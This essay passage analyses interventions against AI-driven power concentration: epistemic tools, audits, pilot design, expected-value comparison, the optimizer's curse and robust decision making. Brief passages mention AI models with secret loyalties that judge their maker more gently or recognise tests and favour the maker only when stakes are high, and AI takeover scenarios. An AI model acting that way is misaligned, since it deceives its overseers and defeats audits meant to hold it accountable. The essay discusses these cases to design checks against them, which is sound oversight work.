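Hadshar next argues that people who correctly understand their own interests are hard to rule against their will. She lists four routes to democratic backsliding, taken from Riedl and colleagues. In two of them, a strong party captures the legislature, as in Hungary, or a populist president bypasses it and appeals directly to voters, as in Venezuela. Both routes require some kind of majority, and she thinks a well-informed public would be less likely to provide one. It would also press courts and legislatures to resist, for example by making it popular for Congress to vote itself more funding.

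The other two ways depend less on voters. An executive can seize powers where the opposition is weak, as in Tunisia, and elites can collude where parties and civil society are weak, as in Indonesia. Hadshar concedes that a very powerful executive could present the public with a fait accompli, though she asks why people wouldn't have seen it coming and organised against it. She also accepts that officials could still collude with powerful companies.

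Informed voters may also knowingly support a leader who weakens the courts, because they fear the other party more. *State of the world 2021* found that political polarisation rose substantially in 40 countries in the decade to 2021, and that it seems to have become more damaging to democracy, especially under governments that don't accept their opponents as legitimate. A provenance tool would do little to change the vote of someone who already believes the reports about the courts and doesn't mind.

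Hadshar expects AI to make understanding matter more, because it could let people understand the world better than was possible before and because good and bad understanding both tend to reinforce themselves. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* explains how this happens. People with good tools can more easily recognise and choose other good tools, while people with bad ones find it harder to notice what is wrong. AI systems also learn from text that earlier systems wrote, so errors can pass from one generation to the next. Keeping a society misinformed used to take many willing helpers, and the public had time to adapt. AI could replace those helpers and change things faster than people can adapt.

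This is a decent argument for starting early, but a weaker one for expecting success, because the same feedback could make things much worse, and Forethought thinks it might be stronger in that direction. AI could flood the public with plausible errors, fake evidence and tailored propaganda. Some people might also end up getting all their information through one AI system, which would give the company controlling it a kind of influence that no newspaper owner has had.

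### Who has to use the tools

Few people will seek out a tool that checks what they read. A commenter on *The good, the bad and the ugly* suggests that most of the task may be getting people to want accurate beliefs. When people feel threatened, they often say and even believe things that show loyalty to their group. Someone seeking power can exploit this by exaggerating threats, or by producing so much noise that people conclude, correctly, that they can't tell what is true.

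Hadshar replies that a few well-placed users are often enough. Journalists could use automated investigation even if nobody else did, and lawyers or economists could trace claims and then use their standing to influence others. A tool that warns people when they are about to do something they'll regret could matter a great deal if a handful of leaders used it. Forethought compares this to weather satellites, which improve everyone's forecasts although almost nobody looks at the satellite data.

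That comparison works less well for tools that help only their users than for tools whose results others will publish or pass on. Forethought says that forecasting, scenario planning and investigation tools are most likely to be beneficial if access is broad, because they could help unsavoury actors as much as everyone else, or more. Hadshar notes the same concern about forecasting for elites. If only ministers and company heads had excellent forecasts, they might use them to stay ahead of the public. A planner who relies on narrow adoption should therefore favour users whose job is to publish what they find.

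Even those users may not adopt the tools. Someone inside the organisation has to risk their own reputation on a new system, and the person who approves the purchase may have something to hide. Building trust in the tools also takes time. Forethought expects unreliable public figures to attack any tool that rates them badly, and perhaps to launch rival ones. It recommends publishing the method so that anyone can check a rating, and hopes this will also help against lawsuits.

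The possibility of lawsuits qualifies Hadshar's claim that you can "just go and build stuff" without legislation. A team can build a prototype that way, but a social network has to agree before corrections can appear beside its posts. A tool that checks a ministry's statements against its internal files needs access to those files, which may require a new law. So the claim holds best for tools that use only public information, which are also the least able to detect hidden plans.

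Hadshar's last premise is that epistemic interventions are roughly uncorrelated with others, since policy work depends on governments and AI companies and could all fail if they turned against it. This is partly right, because a newspaper can keep using an investigation tool after a bill on audits fails. But a government hostile enough to block the bill might also sue the newspaper, and the company that resisted audits might supply the model behind the tool.

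That dependence could undermine the tools without anyone noticing. *What's important in AI for epistemics* points out that those with access to frontier models will have a big advantage in developing such tools. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that, as AI automates research, anyone willing to devote enough computing power will be able to build strong versions quickly. A small charity's forecasting tool could then fall far behind the private tool of the company it is supposed to watch.

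One defence is what Forethought calls a flip test. The tester gives a model two cases that differ only in which company is involved, and checks whether the model judges its own maker more gently. In the Apex story, the council could have asked for the same merger forecast with the names swapped. This would catch a simple bias, but probably not a model that recognises the test or favours its maker only when the stakes are high. Running the same question through models from several companies would help too, as long as the companies don't share an interest in the answer.

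### How well the tools work

Automated forecasting is probably the most advanced epistemic intervention. Forethought considers current systems comparable to strong human forecasters, and developers can keep improving them because forecasts about the near future can soon be checked. But it also warns that AI systems' probabilities aren't consistently reliable, and that the systems often fail to detect when a question is unlike anything they have encountered. Some of the most important questions are unfamiliar in this way, so a system with an excellent record on elections could still be useless for predicting whether an automated army would support a coup.

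Forethought offers designs, cost estimates and prototype ideas for provenance tracing and reliability tracking, but no trials showing that these tools improve users' judgement. Coordination tools have had at least one encouraging test, of a 2024 AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. It helped groups look for common ground, and participants seem to have found it valuable. But finding common ground in an experiment is much easier than getting rival parties to defend a court together.

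In the UK government study, AI models out-persuaded expert canvassers. If that result holds outside the experiment, an AI system could talk an officer out of the false belief that a coup had already succeeded, but a plotter's system could also talk the officer into it. Skill at persuasion doesn't ensure that people end up with truer beliefs, so a system that people trust because it argues well could do great damage if its owner's aims change.

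This is a reason to prefer tools that show people evidence they can check over tools that try to convince them. It also gives attackers a speed advantage. A false report of a successful coup only has to be believed until soldiers have chosen a side, perhaps a few hours, whereas a journalist may need days to expose it. Research suggesting that most people are hard to fool doesn't show how they would behave in those hours.

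### Understanding without leverage

The most serious objection is that, even if the tools worked perfectly and everyone used them, people may understand exactly what is happening and be unable to do anything about it. Plotters who no longer needed human supporters would have no reason to fool them. In the second of the four mapping scenarios, people can already see that the economy no longer needs them, and an investigation tool would only give them more detail.

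Epistemic tools are therefore most valuable while people still have jobs, votes and control over some of the institutions that use force. If people foresee that they will lose these, they can demand safeguards in advance, such as rules on whom military robots obey. A tool that warns them afterwards is nearly worthless. This strengthens Forethought's case for starting early, but it also means that the tools help little unless there are governance and institutional interventions for people to demand.

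Plotters can use the tools too. Forethought worries that forecasting and scenario tools could help people scheme, and that whoever can afford the most computing power might get the best foresight and outmanoeuvre the rest. Coordination tools are more worrying. If officers join whichever side they expect to win, as Singh argues, plotters would gain a lot from showing each officer that others are ready to join. A confidential matchmaking service could do this without exposing the plan. It could ask a hundred officers in private whether they would join, and reveal their names to one another only if enough said yes.

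Defenders could use the same service to find out who would resist. But they usually gain from openness, since a public promise by fifty officers to obey the courts discourages plotters and reassures other officers. Plotters need secrecy. So a tool that helps large groups deliberate in public seems much safer to fund than one that arranges secret agreements between small groups, although the opposition to a repressive government also needs secrecy.

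### What a pilot would have to measure

A typical trial would measure whether users spot more false claims or make better forecasts. A planner also needs to know whether anyone with power then behaves differently, which is much harder to measure. Suppose local reporters normally spot 20% of improper government contracts, a new investigation tool raises this to 40%, and officials cancel one in ten of those that reporters expose. The share of improper contracts that officials cancel then rises from 2% to 4%, and a trial would need many more contracts to detect that 2-point rise than to detect the 20-point rise in contracts spotted.

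A trial would need about 80 improper contracts in each group, with and without the tool, to have an 80% chance of detecting the first effect at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 1,140 in each group to detect the second. It would need even more if the researchers assigned the tool to whole newsrooms, because contracts in the same town tend to have similar outcomes. A small pilot could therefore find a large benefit among readers or reporters but have almost no chance of detecting an effect on officials.

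A useful pilot might give the tool to a random half of a few hundred local newsrooms and council oversight committees. Independent reviewers who don't know which places have the tool would examine government decisions in all of them and list the improper ones. For each improper decision, the researchers would record whether anyone noticed, whether a body with authority responded by holding a hearing, stopping the money or going to court, and whether the officials complied. They would check again a year later, since an official may cancel a contract and then sign it again under another name.

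The researchers should also count improper decisions in each place, including those that nobody exposed. Forethought expects tools that show what is trustworthy to help mostly through deterrence, because people stop telling lies they expect others to catch. If the researchers counted only scandals, they would miss this effect and might even mistake a drop in wrongdoing for a failure of the tool. But fewer scandals could also mean that officials have become better at hiding wrongdoing, so the reviewers would need internal records that neither the reporters nor the tool can see. The results should also include false accusations.

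Even a successful pilot of this kind would only test the tools against ordinary local abuses. Nobody can run a trial on real coups, but researchers could test the tools in exercises with serving officers and officials. In half the exercises, participants would have an independent way to verify reports and contact one another. In all of them, researchers would measure how many participants obeyed an unlawful order and how long the others took to organise resistance. They should then repeat the exercises with the plotters using the same tools.

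## Comparing interventions by expected value

Even good pilot projects would produce results that are hard to compare, such as hidden loyalties that auditors found, contracts that officials cancelled and unlawful orders that officers refused. Expected value puts them on one scale. The planner estimates what an intervention would achieve in each possible scenario, multiplies each estimate by the probability of that scenario, and adds the products. The planner can then compare an audit that matters enormously in one scenario with a reasoning tool that helps a little in all of them.

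The arithmetic is easy, but it needs a number for everything, and in this field most of the numbers will be guesses.

### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often start one step earlier, by asking whether power concentration deserves money at all when they could spend it on, say, preventing pandemics. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created a framework for such comparisons, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives a quantitative version. It has three parts, each of which is a ratio:

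- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

In the product of the three, the percentage solved appears once above the line and once below it, and so does the percentage increase. Both cancel:

(good done / % solved) × (% solved / % increase) × (% increase / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

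Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose people spend $10 million a year on a problem, and solving all of it would reduce risk by five percentage points, so each 1% solved removes 0.05 points. An extra $1 million is a 10% increase in resources. If each 1% increase solves 0.02% of the problem, the extra million solves 0.2% of it and removes 0.01 percentage points of risk.

The formula is true by definition because the middle terms always cancel. It only helps if the three parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Neglectedness usually is, because people can count staff and money. Tractability is usually the hardest to estimate, because it requires a prediction about work that nobody has done yet. This difference may lead people to give neglectedness too much weight, and the essay *Against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours does so.

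The formula is less suited to ranking single interventions. If nobody is working on something, the first dollar increases funding by an infinite percentage. To avoid this, 80,000 Hours assumes that at least $1 million is going towards any problem unless a thorough search shows otherwise. Narrow problems also tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an unusually promising part of global health, and "auditing models for secret loyalties" could look better than "power concentration" for the same reason. The formula is therefore best used to compare power concentration with other problems of similar breadth.

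### Could a problem a hundredth as important compete?

When an interviewer asked Hadshar how she would weigh this problem against threats of extinction, she replied that far fewer people work on it, so it could be "[1/100] as important and still pretty competitive" (80,000 Hours transcript). She was arguing from neglectedness alone and gave no figures.

The remark would be right only if extinction risks already received about a hundred times the resources that AI-driven power concentration does. A few dozen people work on power concentration, so several thousand would have to be working on extinction risks.

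Returns would also have to diminish logarithmically, with each doubling of resources solving the same additional share of the problem. Going from $1 million to $2 million would then achieve as much as going from $100 million to $200 million, so an extra dollar would achieve a hundred times as much in the smaller field. 80,000 Hours thinks logarithmic returns are the most likely pattern. But if the share solved grew with the square root of resources, an extra dollar would achieve only ten times as much, and power concentration would have to be a tenth as important to compete. If returns didn't diminish at all, neglectedness would give it no advantage. In a very small field, returns might increase at first, because a handful of researchers may be unable to run serious trials.

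Finally, *k* has to be about the same for both problems, so that doubling the effort solves a similar share of each. Some people object that a problem may be neglected because it is intractable. Almost two-thirds of global ill health results from ageing in some way, yet very few research institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing. 80,000 Hours says this is partly because many scientists think it is very hard to do. If few researchers work on power concentration for a similar reason, doubling the effort may solve a smaller share of that problem.

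Neglect seems to be fairly weak evidence of intractability here. Scientists have studied ageing enough to form a view of how hard it is, while hardly anyone has tried to prevent AI-driven power concentration. The topic is also new, and it seems urgent only to people who expect AI to become very powerful. None of this shows that the problem is tractable. 80,000 Hours gives some reasons for optimism, such as the fact that almost everybody has an interest in preventing the outcome, but also thinks the economic forces behind it could be too strong to change.

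The headcount also leaves out people who help without meaning to, such as the courts, journalists and competition authorities that work against ordinary concentrations of power. If, to invent a figure, their work is worth nine times as much for the AI problem as the specialists' work, total effort is ten times the specialists' effort, and with logarithmic returns an extra dollar achieves a tenth as much. The hundredfold advantage then shrinks to tenfold, unless extinction risks get just as much indirect help. Hadshar would probably answer that this help is a poor substitute for specialist work. She told 80,000 Hours that she doesn't expect existing efforts to produce alignment audits or law-following AI.

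She also thinks people overstate how permanent an AI takeover would be, since humans might survive one and circumstances could keep changing. If she is right, the gap in importance may be smaller than a hundredfold, and her argument depends less on neglectedness. The remark is a decent reason not to dismiss the problem. But reasonable assumptions about returns or indirect effort can each change the result by a factor of ten, so a funder can't use the remark to decide how much to spend.

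### Effects on other AI risks

The importance of a problem is the good that solving it would do, minus any harm. Preventing power concentration could make other risks worse, because a single dominant developer might reduce the dangers of racing and of bioweapons, and great powers couldn't go to war if one country held all the power. To the extent that this is right, the planner should count preventing concentration as less important.

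80,000 Hours replies that regulation, international coordination and technical safety research could reduce these risks without a dictatorship, that the struggle for power could itself lead powerful actors to take more dangerous gambles, and that many interventions help with both kinds of risk. The second point seems particularly important, because any safety benefits of concentrating power arrive only once somebody has won. One AI developer might be safer than five, but five developers who each believe that only one can survive are probably more dangerous than either.

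The net effect is unclear, but a planner can make more progress by assessing interventions one at a time. Audits, for example, should also help against AI takeover, while wider access to the best models could help both people who misuse them and people who defend against misuse.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that wider access lowers the risk of extreme power concentration by six hundredths of a percentage point and raises the risk of an engineered pandemic by two hundredths. If the pandemic would be *v* times as bad as the power concentration, the net benefit is 6 − 2*v*, measured in hundredths of a percentage point of power concentration risk. This is 4 if the two are equally bad and zero if the pandemic is three times as bad. Someone who considered only power concentration would put the benefit at 6.

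### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A funder is choosing between audits for secret loyalties, public sense-making tools (such as provenance tracing and open-source investigation) and AI capacity for legislatures. The table shows how much each $10 million spent on an option would reduce the risk of extreme power concentration, in hundredths of a percentage point. The reduction depends on which route to concentration turns out to be dominant.

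| Invented scores | Power grab | Economic forces | Epistemic interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Public sense-making tools | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| AI capacity for legislatures | 5 | 5 | 2 |

The funder also needs a credence for each route, meaning a personal probability that it will be the dominant one. These have to come largely from judgement, since two of the routes have no published forecasts. With credences of 50% for a power grab and 25% for each of the others, the expected value of audits is:

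0.5 × 12 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 6.25

The same calculation for all three interventions, with two sets of credences, gives these results:

| Invented credences (power grab / economic / epistemic) | Audits | Tools | Legislatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 / 25 / 25 | 6.25 | 4.0 | 4.25 |
| 20 / 40 / 40 | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A score of 6.25 means that $10 million would lower the risk by 0.0625 percentage points, or one chance in 1,600. Audits rank first by a wide margin with the first set of credences and last with the second, although the scores are the same in both cases.

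The funder can work out where the ranking changes. Let *p* be the credence in a power grab, and suppose the other two routes are equally likely, so each has (1 − *p*)/2. Then:

- audits are worth 12*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 11.5*p*
- tools are worth 3*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 2*p*

These are equal when 13.5*p* = 4.5, so audits beat tools only if the credence in a power grab is above one third. AI for legislatures never comes first if the other two routes are equally likely, but it can if they aren't. With credences of 30/60/10, it scores 4.7, against 3.9 for tools and 3.7 for audits.

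Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if she had to pick one area, she would pick epistemics, because it helps against more of the routes. In the example, epistemic tools help against all three routes, but so does AI for legislatures, and audits have a higher expected value than both when a power grab is likely enough. Helping against several routes is an advantage only if the help on each is large enough. Her preference makes more sense for someone who thinks power grabs are fairly unlikely, or who also counts the benefits of better reasoning for other problems, which the table leaves out.

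The one-third threshold depends on the scores as much as on the credences. If dictatorship after a power grab would be twice as bad as the outcome of the other routes, all the scores in the power-grab column double and the threshold drops to one fifth. A shift effect would raise the threshold. Suppose audits also remove a useful check on governments, and this cancels a third of their benefit against power grabs, cutting their score in that column from 12 to 8. With credences of 50/25/25, audits then score 4.25, the same as AI for legislatures.

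The score of 4 for tools under economic forces is especially uncertain, since it's unclear whether understanding helps people who have lost their economic leverage. If that score were zero, the expected value of tools with credences of 20/40/40 would fall from 4.6 to 3.0, and AI for legislatures would rank first. The table is also based on the assumption that one route will dominate, but Hadshar worries most about combinations of routes. A funder who shares that worry should add a column for a combination, such as a power grab that succeeds because the public is confused, and score each intervention against it separately.

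### The optimizer's curse

A longer list of interventions also makes the planner more likely to overestimate the one that ranks first. Every estimate contains some error, and an intervention usually reaches the top partly because it is very good and partly because the planner overestimated it. So even if the planner is equally likely to overestimate and underestimate each intervention, the estimate for the winner will be too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse. Similarly, when companies bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has often underestimated its costs.

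Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to that paper, give figures for a choice between three options whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the options are equally good, the chosen option is on average 0.85 worse than its estimate. If their true values are one unit apart, the average shortfall is 0.54, and the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are three units apart, the shortfall is 0.07, and the chooser picks the best option 98% of the time. The curse is therefore worst when the options are similar and the estimates are poor, as they probably are in this field.

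Suppose a planner compares twelve interventions whose true values have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 3. The estimates then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.16. The highest of twelve random draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.63 standard deviations above the mean, so the top estimate averages about 10.2. But true differences account for only a tenth of the variance in the estimates (1 out of 1 + 9), so on average only a tenth of the top estimate's lead over the mean is real, and that intervention's true value averages about 5.5.

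The planner's choice is worth 5.5, slightly more than the 5 expected from choosing at random. The statistics blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) points out that the chooser expects too much, but the choice itself may still be sensible. It becomes a bad choice if a better option exists outside the list. For example, a planner who believed the estimate of 10.2 would choose this intervention over a well-tested programme that reliably achieved 7.

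The same post describes how the error can affect a whole plan: someone who picks the intervention with the highest estimated impact in each scenario, then averages those estimates across scenarios, will overestimate what the plan will achieve.

### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the planner would have expected before looking at it, which is called the prior mean. The adjustment is a weighted average:

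adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

α = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (spread of errors)²]

Both spreads are standard deviations. For the twelve interventions, α is 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. The adjusted estimate for the winner is 0.1 × 10.2 + 0.9 × 5, or about 5.5, which matches its average true value.

Shrinking the estimates doesn't change their order if the planner starts with the same expectations for every option and all the estimates are equally unreliable. It can change the order when some are much less reliable than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among thirty imaginary charities. Fifteen had estimates with moderate errors and fifteen had errors four times as large, but the two groups were equally effective on average. The highest estimate came from the unreliable group 93%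 of the time, and choosing that charity was usually a mistake. Choosing the charity with the highest estimate in the reliable group saved nearly twice as many lives as choosing the highest estimate overall. The shrinkage formula gave the reliable estimates a weight of 0.8 and the unreliable ones 0.2, and the chooser then picked the right group about 75% of the time.

Whether this adjustment counts against speculative interventions depends on the prior mean, because an unreliable estimate ends up close to it. In the invented example with credences of 20/40/40, tools score 4.6 and audits 2.8. Suppose the true values have a standard deviation of 1, as before, and the error is 1 for audits, which have at least one sizeable experiment behind them, and 3 for tools. Then α is 0.5 for audits and 0.1 for tools. If the planner expects a typical intervention to score 2, audits come out at 2.4 and tools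 at about 2.3, so the order reverses. If the planner expects 5, audits come out at 3.9 and tools at about 5.0, so tools stay ahead, though by less than before.

Nobody knows which prior mean is right for interventions against power concentration, or how widely their true values vary. In some other fields, people can estimate these from past results. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatically improving the prompts given to AI systems, did so with data from a deployed system. There is no comparable record of attempts to prevent AI-driven dictatorships.

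According to titotal, even GiveWell, a charity evaluator with much better data, doesn't explicitly correct for the curse. GiveWell says its close scrutiny of top charities already reduces the problem, and it separately discounts some weak evidence. For example, it multiplies the estimated income gains from deworming children by 0.13 because the estimate rests almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. A planner could likewise discount interventions supported only by an argument, but would still have to judge how large the discount should be.

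Shared errors make the curse smaller. If a planner overestimates how fast AI will improve, the estimates for audits, tools and legislatures may all be too high together, which is less likely to put the wrong one first. Correcting each estimate as if its error were independent would then correct too much. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on selection bias in experiments, finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's goal. A funder that has already committed its budget mainly needs to rank the interventions correctly, while one that has promised its board a certain reduction in risk also needs an accurate estimate of the size of the effect.

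### When the calculation is informative

Expected value is most useful when every reasonable set of numbers favours the same intervention. In the invented example, a funder whose credence in a power grab is between 45% and 70%, with the rest split equally, will choose audits and doesn't need to settle on an exact figure. The calculation can also show two people what they disagree about. Colleagues arguing about audits and tools might find that they accept all the same scores, but that one puts the probability of a power grab at 25% and the other at 40%.

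An expected value comparison is much less useful when one person supplies all the numbers. Someone who already favours audits will probably give them high scores and also give power grabs a high credence, and the result will be their original opinion, made to look more precise. One precaution is to have different people choose the scores and the credences before anyone calculates a ranking. 80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly change the results of its own framework, and it considers other evidence as well as its scores.

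With shrinkage, when α is 0.1, the prior mean has nine-tenths of the weight in the adjusted estimate, so the planner mostly gets back what they believed before they assessed the intervention. Adding decimal places won't help, and neither will averaging the credences of people who disagree. If a funder thinks the chance of a power grab could be anything from 20% to 50%, expected value favours tools at one end of that range and audits at the other. The funder needs a way to choose that doesn't depend on picking a number in between.

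## Comparing interventions when the probabilities cannot be trusted

Hadshar advises a funder who can't settle on a probability for each route to work on whatever helps against several of them. Decision theorists have rules that don't need exact probabilities, and these are a good test of her advice. If breadth is the best response to not knowing which route matters, the rules should favour broad interventions.

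### The argument for cross-cutting work

Hadshar argues that nobody knows which route matters most, and that an intervention against only one route is wasted if power becomes concentrated in another way. She told 80,000 Hours that improving society's checks and balances therefore seems fairly robust. Epistemic work, her first choice, also helps with other problems from AI. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her, calls epistemic interventions "the most robust" in a summary of the conversation. Qureshi's list of these interventions includes giving legislatures and courts access to the best models, so the argument supports both AI for legislatures and the public sense-making tools in the worked example.

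Hadshar also has two arguments against specialising in power grabs. The first is that she suspects they would come late, when plenty of AI labour may be available to work on the problem, whereas only people alive now can prepare for what happens early. The second is the shift effect. Both are reasons to think that audits achieve less than they seem to, not that breadth is valuable in itself.

However, when Qureshi asked whether deliberate bad actors are more worrying than structural forces, Hadshar said that if she had to pick, she would agree. She added that a world of powerful people acting strategically is probably the one we will get. That could be a reason to give power grabs more weight, although someone can also pursue power through money or propaganda.

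### Worst cases and regrets

Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, describe the standard approach to choosing under uncertainty. The decision-maker first discards any option if another is at least as good in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Almost all researchers accept this step, but here it rules out none of the three options, because audits, tools and AI for legislatures are each the best option against one route. The decision-maker must then choose among the remaining options, and there is no single best way to do that.

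One way is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest. An option's regret in a scenario is how far its result falls short of the best option's result there. The table shows both for the invented scores, with regrets in brackets.

| Invented scores (regrets) | Power grab | Economic forces | Epistemic interference | Worst score | Largest regret |
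|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audits | 12 (0) | 0 (5) | 1 (5) | 0 | 5 |
| Public sense-making tools | 3 (9) | 4 (1) | 6 (0) | 3 | 9 |
| AI capacity for legislatures | 5 (7) | 5 (0) | 2 (4) | 2 | 7 |

Maximin ranks the tools first, since they score at least 3 whatever happens. Minimax regret ranks audits first and the tools last. Yet *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of models that combine economics and climate science, counts both rules as robust decision-making.

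Maximin and regret disagree because maximin considers only an option's lowest score, while regret measures how much a planner loses by choosing the wrong option. Under maximin, audits would lose even if they scored 1,000 against power grabs. In the example, a planner can lose at most nine points if a power grab is the dominant route, and at most five if either of the others is. Funding the tools brings some benefit in every case, but gives up three-quarters of the achievable benefit in the power-grab case, where the choice matters most.

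Even the support from maximin is shaky, because it depends on applying the rule to benefits, and people usually apply it to overall outcomes. Suppose that without any intervention the risk of extreme power concentration would be 5 percentage points if power grabs were the dominant route and 3 points if either of the other two routes were (these numbers are also invented). The worst case is then a power grab whichever intervention the funder chooses. The remaining risk would be 4.88 points with audits, 4.95 with AI for legislatures and 4.97 with the tools, so maximin now favours audits. The regrets stay the same, because the starting risk in each column cancels out.

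Hadshar's other two arguments support her conclusion more strongly. If audits arrive too late or partly shift the risk, their score against power grabs should be lower than 12. With the other scores unchanged, minimax regret favours audits if that score is above 10, AI for legislatures if it is between 7 and 10, and the tools if it is below 7. The shift effect in the earlier example cut the score to 8, which would be enough to make AI for legislatures the choice. A funder who wants to follow Hadshar's advice should therefore look into how well audits would work against a power grab, which is much more informative than the number of routes an intervention covers.

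Minimax regret has its own weakness, which is that adding an option the funder won't choose can change which of the other options is chosen. Suppose a new economic policy scores 12 against economic forces and 0 against the other routes. Audits would then have a regret of 12 under economic forces, and the new policy would have a regret of 12 under power grabs. The largest regret would still be 9 for the tools and 7 for AI for legislatures, so the choice would move from audits to AI for legislatures.

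Many people find this irrational, but it is defensible because the new policy shows that more was at stake under economic forces than anyone had realised. Either way, a planner should search for missing options before using the rule, especially options against economic forces, since the coverage table listed almost none.

### Finding out where a plan fails

Both rules choose from a fixed list. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, developed a method for improving the list. They replace the question of what the long-term future will bring with the question of which actions today would be consistent with our long-term interests. The method, called robust decision making, has four steps:

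1. The planners propose one or more options and agree on what would count as success.
2. They use a computer model to run each option through hundreds or thousands of different futures, without first deciding which are likely.
3. They search the results for the conditions that the failures have in common. Software can find, for example, that a plan nearly always fails when two particular variables are both low.
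4. They redesign the option to cope with those conditions and test it again.

*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a project proposal on LessWrong, illustrates this with the board game Othello. A team does better to test a simple strategy, such as keeping as many moves available as possible, on a few billion simulated games than to plan around the opponent's most likely moves. One surprise would make a plan based on those predictions useless. If the simple strategy does badly in the endgame, the team can start playing it and work on the endgame in the meantime.

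The Colorado River, which supplies nearly 40 million people and more than 4.5 million acres of farmland, is one of the largest real cases. For a study completed in 2012, the US Bureau of Reclamation and the seven states that share the river combined many possible sequences of river flow with six demand scenarios and two sets of operating assumptions. This gave 23,508 futures, and a simulation followed the river's dams and users month by month to 2060 in each of them. Two of the main goals were to keep Lake Mead above 1,000 feet and to let an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year flow to the lower states over any ten years. (An acre-foot is about 1,200 cubic metres.)

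Under existing management, the system missed these goals in many futures. The analysts found that the lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and there was an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. Such conditions had occurred in the historical record, so they were plausible.

The planners then tested four packages of measures, such as desalination and water conservation. Under each package, new projects started only when lake levels or flows fell below set limits. In futures where the supply declined, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected the lake less well but cost between $4.75 billion and $5.25 billion a year. The states could discuss this trade-off without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

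The analysis used probabilities only at the end. Follow-up work by Bloom in 2015 found that if there was about a 30% chance of a severe decline in supply, these measures would probably not be enough, and the region would need more drastic ones such as water markets. Judging whether a probability is above or below 30% is much easier than estimating it exactly.

People who use this method usually look for options that do well enough in many futures, instead of the best option in one. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) assesses this principle, known as robust satisficing, using ideas from decision theory and voting theory. It works rather like a vote, with the win going to the option that is good enough in the most futures. In the worked example, if a score of 3 is good enough, the tools win because they reach it on all three routes. If the threshold is 5, AI for legislatures wins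 because it reaches 5 on two routes and the tools do so on only one. The planner therefore needs a reason for the threshold, such as a legal standard. A water agency often has one, but nobody has set an acceptable level of risk for AI-driven dictatorship.

### Why this is hard to do for AI

The LessWrong proposal reported no known use of this kind of modelling for AI governance. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), which uses minimax regret, is probably the closest application to AI policy so far. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among research to make its models more capable, research to make them safer, and serving customers. At full speed the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, and AI goes from automating coding to outperforming top experts in 18 months. A regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works.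 Gan compares the chosen rule with the one a regulator would have picked knowing how well it works.

Committing early has little downside unless safety research also makes the models more capable. This holds only for the technologies Gan tested, and the size of the benefits depends heavily on the assumed danger. Diverting computing power from customers to early safety research lowers an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe to 51%, and an assumed 25% chance to 14%. Gan presents these figures as results of a scenario built on risk judgements. The catastrophe in that scenario is humans losing control of AI, so the figures don't directly measure the risk of people using AI to seize power.

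The paper still helps show what is missing here, above all a model that links actions to outcomes. Gan assumes that halving the computing power for capability research slows progress to about 71% of its previous pace. That figure is debatable, but it lets the model calculate what a policy would do. There is no comparable formula for how much ten more auditors would lower the chance of a coup, or how much a better-informed legislature would slow a president who is weakening the courts. The Colorado planners had decades of measurements and knew how water moves through a dam, whereas 23,508 simulated futures for power concentration would mostly be variations on the planner's own guesses.

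RAND, the research organisation where Lempert and colleagues developed robust decision making, has mainly studied AI crises through exercises with human participants. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises in which 119 participants responded to an AI-designed virus that had been released by accident. Rich Girven says the wider programme ran nine crisis scenarios a total of 52 times in a year. Such exercises can reveal that nobody knows who is authorised to shut down a system, but there are far too few of them to map the conditions in which a policy fails. Girven says the aim was to prepare for such crises, not to predict them. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly argues that the United States should concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course advanced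 AI takes, and keep as many long-term options as possible.

A good model would also bring risks. *Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI* warns that if several think tanks used versions of the same model, they might all fail in the same way. AI companies could also run a public version to predict what the think tanks would do and pre-empt them. The second risk seems more serious for power concentration than for most problems, because the third step produces a list of the conditions in which the safeguards fail, which a plotter would want.

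A planner without a model can still borrow the third step on a small scale. Let *A* be the score of audits against power grabs and *p* the credence in a power grab, with the rest split equally between the other two routes. With the other invented scores unchanged, audits have a higher expected value than the tools only if

*p* > 4.5 / (*A* + 1.5)

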